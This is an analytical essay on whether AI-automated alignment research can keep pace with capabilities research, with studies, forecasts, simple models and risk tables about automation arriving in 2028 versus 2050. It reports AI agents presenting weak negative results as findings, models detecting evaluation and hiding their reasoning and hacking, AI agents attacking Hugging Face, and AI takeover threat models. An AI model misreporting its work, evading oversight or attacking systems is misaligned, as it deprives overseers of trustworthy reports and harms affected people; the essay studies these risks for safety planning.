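Plans to use each generation of AI to align the next depend on a model being able to align a more capable successor. In an early attempt at this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The unfinished version had some initial training on alignment-related data but lacked most of the alignment training Anthropic gives its products. Sonnet 5 worked on ten failures together, because fixing one can make another worse.

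It tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, stands at 72%.

This experiment is more relevant to the plan than the tests on small models, but its evidence is weaker. Petri was an independent test in the main experiment, but here the agent was trying to raise the Petri score. Anthropic's full training also has to deal with many problems besides these ten. Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than its student, scoring 156 to the student's 158 on an index that combines many capability benchmarks. People had again supplied the list of failures.

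Neither part of the study covers hidden or very rare failures, for which no benchmark exists. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive later rounds of reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers use heavily to make models more capable. They expect some serious failures to appear only when agents work for days. An automated researcher that needs many long runs to observe a failure can no longer try hundreds of fixes in a weekend. For that reason, they warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

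### What AI has done for capabilities research

The evidence on capabilities research covers whole companies as well as single experiments. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, using Anthropic's version of the same capability index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

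METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica, it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But this was not a controlled experiment, and METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how it reached its 80% figure for AI's share.

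In November, OpenAI published success rates for individual tasks in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, coding agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the period, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out.

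Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Engineers can presumably test such code quickly, so clear feedback is not enough to make a task easy for AI. The difference also suggests that AI may speed up some parts of capabilities research before others.

These success rates probably leave out much of the work that is hardest to judge. In an earlier report from September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI says it measured success only on tasks whose outcomes it could determine. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also wrote that it could not assume progress in alignment and safety would keep pace.

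The agents may be getting better at supplying ideas. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement in the November report, and when asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited humans. They said the company's Codex agent had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage over the agents.

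### Two papers that agents could not write

Most tests of automated research give agents a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested an agent without giving it one. They obtained two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave the central question of each paper to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and open access to the web. The original authors then reviewed what the agent had written. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

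The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled the human authors' ideas. They then tested them on small or artificial datasets, got negative results that were too weak to mean much, and presented these results as findings. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and were confident in rejecting both.

More time or money would probably not have helped, because both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach. The agents requested dozens of rounds of AI reviews, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats. A run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

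Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have also come out since. Even so, the results contrast sharply with those of Chen and colleagues, whose agents used the same model, Opus 4.8. The model beat experienced safety researchers when it had a score to improve, but its work fell well short of ordinary conference standards when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. The comparison is rough because the software around the model differed, but having a score appears to have mattered a great deal.

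### The comparison nobody has made

None of these results shows whether AI speeds up safety research less than capabilities research. Testing that would take an experiment in which the same agents worked on matched tasks from both fields with equal resources. The existing studies differ in nearly every respect. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had $3,000 for six days, while the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI per day at list prices in October. METR estimated the progress of a whole company, and Chen and colleagues measured improvements in small models over a weekend.

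Much of the material for a fair comparison of automated safety and capabilities research exists. PostTrainBench, one of the benchmarks that Kirgis and colleagues list, gives agents a fixed amount of time to train small language models to answer questions better. That is close to a capabilities version of the work by Chen and colleagues, who have released their code and benchmarks. Someone could run the same agents on both, with the same chips and time limit.

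The results would still need a common unit, since closing 60% of a deception gap is not obviously more or less progress than raising a question-answering score by ten points. Researchers could use human time, measuring how many hours experienced people need to match the agents in each field if they can see their scores and try again. A second pair of tests would use shadow evaluations, one with unpublished safety papers and the other with capabilities papers. It would need many more than two papers, and each takes experts days to review.

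*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far automation has gone and how it affects AI progress and human oversight. It recommends that companies track whether safety or capabilities research is being automated faster. The easiest ways are to test AI systems on research tasks from both fields and to survey employees about how much AI helps them. Randomised trials, in which some people work with AI and others without, would give better evidence but take much more effort.

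Several of their other measures concern oversight. Companies would record how often they use AI for high-stakes decisions, how researchers divide their time, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process. They would also check finished work to see how many errors human reviewers had missed, which would supply some of the error rates that the theory of hard-to-supervise tasks lacks.

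Chan, Padarath and colleagues agree that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. The same difficulty affects the proposed measures. A survey might show that AI makes safety staff twice as productive when they are only producing twice as many benchmark results. Tests of research skill would also favour safety tasks with a clear score, because those are easiest to turn into tests.

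One team that builds test environments for automated alignment research has found it hard to judge whether a run has gone well. In each run, many agents submit a couple of hundred findings over about 16 hours, each scored by a hidden measure. The team has tried using the scores, surveying researchers and reading transcripts in detail. It currently finds it most useful to copy an agent's conversation partway through a run and ask the copy what it is working on.

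### Does the measurable part decide the outcome?

An optimist could conclude that safety work speeds up as readily as capabilities work once it has a measurable target. For a few dollars an hour, the agents made progress on all ten failures, including deception and power seeking, which are central worries about advanced AI. If so, safety research needs more and better benchmarks, and the lag would shrink as people built them.

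A pessimist could accept all of that and reply that the measurable problems don't determine whether an advanced system is safe. The most dangerous failures may be ones that nobody has a benchmark for, or that a capable model would hide during the test. The optimist's conclusion would hold for these failures only if fixing the measurable ones also reduced them.

Chen and colleagues found that when their agents worked on only one benchmark for a failure, the result did not generalise. The agents needed several different measures of the failure before their methods reliably reduced it elsewhere. If progress on one measure doesn't carry over even to other measures of the same failure, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a failure that no one has thought to measure. Researchers could test this directly by planting an extra flaw in the target models, leaving it out of the agents'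 benchmarks, and checking afterwards whether the methods had reduced it.

Capabilities research also includes work that has no clear score, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were bad at open-ended questions with no obvious connection to safety. Yet Anthropic's capability scores rose about twice as fast as before. Humans apparently supplied enough of the judgement that AI's help with the rest made a large difference. The same division of labour could work in safety research, but the benefit would depend on how much of the work has a clear score.

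Suppose that scored work takes up 80% of the time in capabilities research and 30% in safety research. These percentages are invented for illustration. If AI makes scored work ten times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged, Amdahl's law implies that capabilities research speeds up by a factor of 3.6 and safety research by a factor of 1.4. Safety research would fall behind even though the agents were equally good at scored work in both fields.

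## Arrival in 2028 or in 2050: which conclusions change

If safety research falls behind once AI automates AI research, work done beforehand might compensate. The later automation arrives, the more of that work people can do. Several well-known forecasters think it could easily arrive within two years, though they aren't all forecasting the same event.

### What forecasters expect

Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, gave AI companies about a 50% chance of automating the whole research process, not just the coding, by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project and used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI. Six weeks later, in November, after METR had published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive sooner, during 2027. They also gave a 35–65%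 chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, which would mean a takeoff period of months.

Their simplest methods extend recent trends and give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's own model, restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate of AI's contribution, gives a median of February 2027, partly because it includes the extra speed that further automation would bring. But less than three months before METR's estimate, even the most aggressive version of that model had given a chance of under 4% for such a large speedup by November. Lifland and colleagues had not settled on an explanation for this mismatch when they published, so the exact dates are less reliable than the rough agreement between methods.

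These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. In August, the AI Futures Project made its forecasts explicitly conditional on progress going as fast as technically feasible, because its members had been accounting for possible government intervention in different ways. If governments agreed next year to hold AI back until 2040, that would not show the forecasts were wrong.

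Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed down and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also points out that people use "timelines" to mean several things, including the time until AI has a given ability, until it changes the physical world, and until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. The last of these is the deadline for safety research, and it need not coincide with any capability milestone.

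Later dates still have some probability. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the chance of fully automated coding, an easier milestone, at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, leaving 20% for later years. He had lowered these from the model's 70% and nearly 90%, which seemed too confident. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it, superforecasters most of all. AI company leaders had overestimated it, but only slightly. This is a reason to give less weight to 2050, although 18 months of fast progress can't show that the final steps to full automation will be quick.

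Forecasts have also moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model predicted fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Research plans that take years can't change with every such revision. Mowshowitz argues that a good plan has to work if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and needs a fallback if it doesn't.

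### A simple model of the date

An invented model can show when the date matters. Let S be the total safety progress that researchers have made by the end of the takeoff period, in years of progress at today's pace. Then

S = dY + bW/a.

Here Y is the number of years before AI automates AI research, and d is the share of the safety work from those years that still applies to the systems that emerge from takeoff. W is the capabilities progress that remains when automation happens, measured in years at today's pace. During takeoff, capabilities research goes a times as fast as today, and safety research goes b times as fast. Takeoff therefore lasts W/a years, and safety research makes b years of progress in each of them.

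Suppose that W and a are both 10, so that takeoff lasts one year. Counting from the end of 2026, Y is 2 if automation comes at the end of 2028 and 24 if it comes at the end of 2050. The table gives S for two values of d and two values of b:

| Share of early work that still applies | 2028, safety speedup 10 | 2028, safety speedup 2 | 2050, safety speedup 10 | 2050, safety speedup 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
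| All (d = 1) | 12 | 4 | 34 | 26 |
| A quarter (d = 0.25) | 10.5 | 2.5 | 16 | 8 |

If making the new systems safe takes 10 years' worth of progress and all early work applies, the date changes the outcome only when safety research gets the smaller speedup. Researchers then have made 4 years' worth of progress in the 2028 case, which is too little, and 26 in the 2050 case, which is enough. With the larger speedup, they succeed on either date. If the problem takes only 3 years' worth of progress, they succeed in all four cases in the top row, and if it takes 50, they fail in all four.

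If only a quarter of early work applies, the arrival date doesn't affect whether researchers solve a problem that requires 10 units of work. Whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2050, they succeed with the larger speedup and fail with the smaller one. People who accept these assumptions would do better to debate the size of the speedup than the arrival date.

More generally, the later date changes the outcome only if the amount of work required lies between the totals for the two dates. Those totals differ by 22d, which is 22 years' worth of progress if all early work applies and 5.5 if a quarter does. The speedups determine where this range lies, but not its width.

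People disagree about how much safety work is required. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as arguing that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. They disagree partly because they have different targets, since a risk can fall a great deal without becoming very small. But Amodei's position also fits the view that researchers would otherwise fall just short of the work required, while Lifland's fits the view that they would fall far short. If Lifland is right, an arrival in 2030 instead of 2028 would change little, but an arrival in 2050 could still change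 a lot.

### Will early work still apply?

The share d is probably the least certain number in the model. With a requirement of 10 and a safety speedup of 2, researchers in the 2050 case succeed only if at least a third of their early work still applies.

Some safety research will stay useful longer than the rest. A training method that makes a particular model less sycophantic may be worthless for a system built on other principles, and Anthropic has seen one finding from automated research fail to carry over from small models to its production models. A proof about what a monitor can detect, or a sound way of combining evidence, could stay useful for decades. The judgement researchers gain from ten years of watching their ideas fail could last as long.

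If advanced AI arrives late, it is also more likely to be built by a different method. AI that arrives in 2027 will very likely be of the current kind, but by 2045 it may not be. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that today's approach may be unusually safe. Current models first learn from human text and so gain a detailed understanding of human values, which makes it relatively easy to train them to act on those values. Developers would probably find it much harder to instil human goals in a system that had learned from scratch by winning strategy games such as StarCraft.

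Such a change would make less of the early work applicable and the remaining problem harder. In the model, if the requirement rose from 10 to 30, researchers in 2050 with a safety speedup of 2 would fail even if all their earlier work applied.

### A field that grows

The model also holds the amount of safety research done each year constant until automation. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, a source of money and staff for AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year and could continue to do so for another 10 to 20 years.

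If the safety field grew at the lower rate of 10% a year and its progress grew in proportion, it would make about 88 years' worth of progress at today's pace in the 24 years to the end of 2050, compared with only 2.1 in two years. Progress probably would not grow in proportion. With the harsh penalty for parallel work from the comparison of slow and fast companies (a power of 0.4), the total by the end of 2050 falls to about 38. If a quarter of that progress applies and takeoff adds another 2 years' worth, researchers still end up with more than 11, enough to solve the problem that takes 10.

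This is the best argument in the model for caring about the date even when most early work becomes obsolete. It depends on the field growing, and some of the things that could delay advanced AI until 2050 would prevent that. Forethought mentions that the movement could fizzle out, lose its money or drift away from its goals. Much of the movement's wealth is invested in the leading AI companies. An AI winter, meaning a collapse of investment and interest in AI, would cut the value of those investments, so it would shrink the field as well as delay advanced AI.

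wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects even a deliberate pause to cause such a winter. The post attributes AI progress to two forces, cheaper computing and rising investment, and argues that investment would be hard to restart once it lost momentum. It concludes that now may be the best chance humanity will ever have to build superintelligence. The claim about investment is plausible, but the conclusion also depends on a value judgement, that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

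### Is takeoff slower at a later date?

The comparison so far uses a one-year takeoff for both 2028 and 2050. Forethought expects a later takeoff to be slower, for two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips, and expanding chip production. Software improvements come fastest and AI will probably automate them first, so an early takeoff is likely to rely on them. Second, if each improvement in AI is harder to achieve than people now think, automation will come later and progress after it will also be slower.

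Recent evidence suggests that the link also works in the other direction. Overall, the evidence that brought Davidson's timelines forward also made him think that progress would be more likely to keep accelerating after automation. His *Updates from METR report* (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. METR's findings made him much more confident in the first stage, because a moderate gain in capability had greatly increased the supply of labour. In an earlier version, he considered the second stage nearly as uncertain as before. Progress had roughly doubled without a shortage of computing power, which rules out the strictest views about such shortages, but one could still occur later.

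Researchers who share a model can still disagree about the length of takeoff. The most important setting in the AI Futures Project's model is how quickly AI systems improve at "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments. According to the AI Futures Project, replacing Kokotajlo's value with Lifland's lengthens the time from automated coding to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. Halstead adds a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for sequential steps in real research that no one has thought to include.

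A slower takeoff helps safety researchers only if their own work doesn't slow down by the same proportion. In the 2050 case where a quarter of early work applies and the safety speedup is 2, the total is 8. If takeoff lasts two years instead of one because capabilities have become harder to improve, and safety research keeps its speedup, the total rises to 10, which is just enough. If takeoff lasts two years because AI is half as useful in both fields, safety research makes half as much progress per year for twice as long, and the total stays at 8.

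Takeoff could also be faster in 2050, because the world will probably have many more chips by then, so a company could run far more copies of the first automated researcher. This matters most if something other than hardware, such as a missing idea, had been holding AI back.

Forethought's reasoning seems the stronger of the two for most routes to a late arrival, because if research still isn't automated in 2045, AI probably proved hard to improve. But then some of the benefit that people credit to the later date comes from the slower takeoff, and a slow takeoff beginning in 2028 would bring that part too.

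### Years on the calendar and years with capable systems

Some safety experiments need AI systems similar to the dangerous ones. For these experiments, the useful measure is how long researchers can study such systems before it is too late.

Consider two invented histories that both lead to automated research at the end of 2050. In one, AI reaches a level just short of automation at the end of 2030 and stays there for 20 years because the last obstacles are stubborn. In the other, AI stays near its present level until the end of 2048, when a new idea carries it to automation in two years. Suppose that a year of safety work on weaker systems is worth a tenth of a year of work on nearly automated ones:

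| History | Years with weaker systems | Years with nearly automated systems | Useful safety progress before takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation in 2028 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Automation in 2050 after a long plateau just below it | 4 | 20 | 20.4 |
| Automation in 2050 after a sudden advance | 22 | 2 | 4.2 |

The two histories that end in 2050 differ from each other almost as much as the plateau differs from arrival in 2028. Readers can't tell which of the two 2050 histories a forecast means if it gives only a date.

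Competition tends to shorten the time safety researchers have with capable systems. If each company trains its next model as soon as it can, they may have only months with one generation before a stronger one replaces it. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's plan for slowing down, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the plan would spread development over "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year. The extra years would help much less if they came before anyone had a system worth studying.

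Racing brings capable systems sooner, so the useful research can also begin sooner. This is a good argument for racing if the companies then slow down. But if racing brings a nearly automated system forward by two years and cuts the time before full automation from two years to six months, safety researchers start earlier but have only a quarter of the time to work with it. Slowing down too early is also risky, because it could cause the late burst of progress that Christiano hoped to avoid.

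Forethought thinks that in a slower takeoff people could also employ human-level AI researchers for an extended period, and that this labour would be much easier to buy than the labour of human experts.

But a year with a more capable system may also teach researchers less about alignment. Kokotajlo warned the Senate that AI systems are increasingly able to detect when people are evaluating them, that their written reasoning reveals less than it used to, and that they are getting better at hacking and so at hiding what they have done. He cited the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. These agents had apparently had some alignment training and reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests.

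If Kokotajlo is right about this trend, today's systems are especially valuable because people can still read much of their reasoning. Even with better models to study, researchers in 2050 might have worse evidence about those models' goals. The table's assumption that a year with weaker systems is worth only a tenth as much may therefore be too pessimistic.

### Estimates of risk by arrival date

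Few people have published estimates of how the risk from AI varies with its arrival date. A 2022 forum thread asked for them. The fullest answer gave these chances of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects:

| Arrival of AI with general human-level ability | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of catastrophe if it arrives then |
|---|---|---|
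| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

These numbers are out of date. The first period has passed, and few people who follow the field closely would still give the second only 8%. How the risk changes with the arrival date is more interesting than the dates themselves. Moving arrival from 2028 to 2050 lowers the estimated risk by only ten percentage points. In the simple model, this roughly corresponds to a 10% chance that the date decides the outcome, a 50% chance that catastrophe happens whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2050, and a 40% chance that it happens in neither case.

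The respondent's reasons fit this reading. The respondent saw a 10% chance that alignment would be fairly easy, in which case the date would hardly matter. They saw another 20% chance of success mainly through hard technical work, probably with weaker AI helping to align stronger AI, and thought extra time would help most in that case. The remaining 20% chance of success depended on governments or companies slowing down. The respondent guessed that later dates would help slightly in that case too, but worried that the leading developers might by then care less about alignment.

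Mowshowitz's more recent judgement covers only the early date. He hasn't seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. That implies that making it safe requires much more work than researchers can do in a year or so, but it leaves open whether they could finish that work by 2050.

Forethought compares automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It expects the risk of an AI takeover to be lower on the later dates, because the safety field will have grown, other sciences will have advanced and takeoff will probably be slower. It gives no figure for that risk. It does estimate how good the future would be if humanity avoided a takeover, by multiplying four probabilities:

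- that fewer than 20 people do not end up with nearly all the world's resources;
- that no other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic, does lasting damage;
- that enough of the people in power have good values to start from;
- that those people then reflect well and manage to trade with others who have different values.

Two contributors, Mia and Will, made separate estimates. Mia's figures for 2035, for instance, give 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.27.

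| Automated AI research by the end of | Mia | Will |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Will and Mia both think the middle date is best. Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, slightly more than Forethought reports, but the order stays the same. Their agreement is weak evidence, because Mia's estimates are three to five times as high as Will's, and Forethought says the same exercise on another day could easily have favoured 2027. Both contributors had originally expected the latest date to come out best.

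The comparison helps show that a later date can reduce the danger from AI systems while increasing other dangers. By Forethought's reasoning, someone who cares only about AI takeover should prefer that advanced AI arrive in 2045 rather than 2035, but someone who cares about all the consequences might not.

The arrival date can affect what people should do now even if it doesn't affect whether safety research keeps up. If advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in 2027 or 2035, a person who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should, on Forethought's numbers, concentrate on 2027 instead if they could lower it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well be able to do that. Funders may not, because no one can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety in a year.

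### Governments, rivals and the public

By 2050, much more than the amount of safety research will have changed. In Forethought's 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies automates AI research in a world much like the present one, with no binding international agreement and little use of AI in government. By 2035, officials and companies will have had nearly a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as today's. By 2045, AI will probably have been part of the economy for many years, and China will be about as likely as the United States to lead.

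The arrival date can change the source of a danger without changing its size much. Mia puts the chance that fewer than 20 people gain control of nearly everything at 24% for the 2027 scenario and 25% for 2045. For 2027, about 19 of the 24 percentage points come from a coup in a dominant United States and 5 from a dominant China. For 2045, China accounts for nearly all of the 25 points. A policy against coups inside American AI companies therefore loses much of its value if AI arrives late.

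Safety researchers may also lose influence. Many now work at the leading companies or collaborate with them, so a new method has a fair chance of reaching the people who train the models. Forethought expects this access to shrink if governments take over AI development or it moves to China. The total in the simple model would then include research that nobody uses.

Some preparation takes years to have much effect. Forethought gives the examples of outreach to students, support for politicians early in their careers, and a safety research community in China, which would do little by 2027 but could matter by 2035 or 2045. People would have to begin this work long before they knew whether advanced AI would arrive early or late.

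Public familiarity with AI is harder to predict from the arrival date. When the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, its largest error was about how prominent AI had become in public opinion, because the survey it had chosen showed no progress. The group itself thought AI had become much more prominent. A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) trusted the survey more, and thought most of the public had ignored the Hugging Face attack or dismissed it as hype, while governments and AI company employees had taken it seriously. If a conspicuous incident can leave most people unmoved, 22 more years of ordinary use might make the public comfortable with AI but no better prepared for it.

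### Which parts of AI 2027 and AI 2040 depend on the date?

*AI 2027* describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents automate most of its research by mid-2027 and speed up its progress tenfold. The agents eventually produce a superhuman AI researcher. In the story, an arms race with China intensifies, alignment efforts become increasingly tenuous, and misaligned superintelligence emerges by the end of 2027.

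Events have already tested how much of this depends on the exact schedule. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, while most of its other predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the takeoff predicted for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%. By November, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

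None of these revisions gave OpenBrain's safety researchers a better method, so a delay of a year or two mostly moves the same story along the calendar. A delay until 2050 would change more of it:

| Premise of AI 2027 | If arrival moves to 2050 |
|---|---|
| An American company leads | Much less certain |
| Governments are unprepared and no treaty binds the companies | Could change, but doesn't have to |
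| AI automates research in one sudden advance | Depends more on how AI improves than on the year |
| Automation arrives before researchers can align the automated researchers | Changes only if early work transfers or the field grows enough |
| A close rival makes the leader unwilling to stop | The rival may change, but the pressure need not |

The first two premises concern the state of the world at a particular time. Some premises like these have proved inaccurate even over short periods. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project concedes that this has apparently not happened. The estimate that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind was roughly right, since the measured gap was about seven months.

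The last two premises concern the order of events, and they contribute most to the bad ending. A reader who accepts them for 2027 needs a specific reason to reject them for 2050, such as a theory of alignment that still holds for later models. Readers who think alignment is easy should reject the bad ending even for 2027.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040* compares the deal to arms control and notes that it still allows research on aligning and controlling AI. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the world spends the decade solving alignment, spreading power widely and keeping the process reversible.

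The simple model shows why the arrival date can mislead. Suppose AI automates research at the end of 2030 and an agreement stretches takeoff over ten years by holding capabilities research to today's pace. If safety research has a speedup of 2 and a quarter of early work applies, researchers have made 21 years' worth of progress by the end of 2040. If automation instead comes at the end of 2039 and takeoff lasts one year, they have made about 5. Both histories reach the same level of AI in 2040, but only the first gives researchers ten years with automated help and systems worth studying.

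The plan depends heavily on when automation would otherwise arrive, because the two governments need to agree before then. They have several years to negotiate and set up inspections if that date is 2030, but only about one year if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027. For this plan, the difference between 2027 and 2030 may matter more than the difference between 2030 and 2050.

The decade would also disrupt institutions. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans are still in paid work by the mid-2030s. Governments would have more time to respond than in AI 2027 but also far more change to deal with, so these ten years might prepare them less well than ten ordinary years would.

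*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would hold back superintelligence until developers can build it safely, without setting a year. This condition works equally well whether the problem takes 3 years of research or 50, as long as the agreement lasts. But someone has to decide when the condition has been met, and a wrong safety assessment could end the treaty too early in any year.

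## How elapsed time enters the risk of catastrophe

If advanced AI arrives later, safety researchers have more time, but people are also exposed for longer to whatever dangers already exist. A delay makes catastrophe less likely only if the extra research reduces the risk by more than the longer exposure increases it.

Suppose someone climbs a ladder of 20 rungs on a windy day. Each rung carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a slip, and each minute carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that a gust blows the ladder over. A one-minute climb carries a risk of about 2% from slips and 0.1% from wind. In a ten-minute climb, the risk from slips is still about 2%, but the risk from wind rises to about 1%. Going slower helps only if the climber uses the extra time to make the climb safer, perhaps by tying the ladder to the wall.

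Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks, which build up over time, from step risks, which come with each advance. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives asteroid strikes and nuclear war as examples of state risks, and the creation of the first superintelligence as an example of a step risk.

McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. Natural disasters on that scale have a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per century, so a year's delay adds only 0.0001 points of natural risk, far less than the research removes. Engineered pathogens and other new technologies are a larger concern. On McAleese's figures, delay increases the total risk if all the other dangers together add more than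 a point a year.

Bostrom, too, thought the state hazard of a world without advanced AI was low compared with the step hazard of building it. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. We see no civilisations spreading through space, so something probably stops them. Runaway AI is unlikely to be the obstacle, because it would presumably spread visibly too. So some other danger, possibly one that comes before advanced AI, may be larger than it looks. But the obstacle could also lie in the past, for example if life very rarely begins.

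### When faster progress is safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask how the pace of technological progress affects the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. They distinguish risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress. If the danger at any moment depends only on the level of technology, the total risk is the risk per year at each level multiplied by the years spent there, added up across levels. Progressing through the same levels twice as fast therefore halves the total risk. People living through the faster path may think it is more dangerous because they reach the risky levels sooner, but they also spend less time at those levels.

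If the danger comes from progress itself, the answer depends on how hazard rises with pace. Suppose that monthly hazard is proportional to the pace of progress raised to the power ζ. The total risk over a given stretch is then proportional to the pace raised to the power ζ − 1. Doubling the pace has these effects:

| ζ | Total risk over the same stretch |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | Unchanged |
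| 2 | Doubles |

The middle row describes a series of experiments, each with a fixed chance of disaster regardless of how many run at once. The last row could describe progress so fast that nobody notices the early warnings.

Unlike slowing down, stopping for good avoids all the remaining steps, but it leaves the world with its present state hazard forever. At 0.1% a year, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for the present in a simulation, the chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years is 63%. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this holds even if hazard rises more than proportionally with pace, as long as there is any state risk.

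This is a weaker argument for speeding up AI than it may seem, because the result assumes that all technologies speed up together, including protective ones. It also relies on governments becoming more willing to pay for safety as their countries grow richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which only the dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on their old schedule, and the chance of long-term survival drops from a positive number to zero. This example is much closer to the fear that AI will speed up capabilities research first.

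### The danger during takeoff

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to AI companies during the takeoff period, which in this model starts a little earlier, when AI fully automates coding. AI is a source of both kinds of hazard here. A company takes a step whenever it trains a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, but a system already in use also has more chances to act against its developers with every month that passes. At any moment,

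hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × rate of advance] × e^(−S).

The terms are:

- **F** is capability, which rises from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end.
- **h(F)** is the state hazard per month of operating a system of that capability.
- **k(F)** is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Multiplying it by the rate of advance turns it into a monthly figure.
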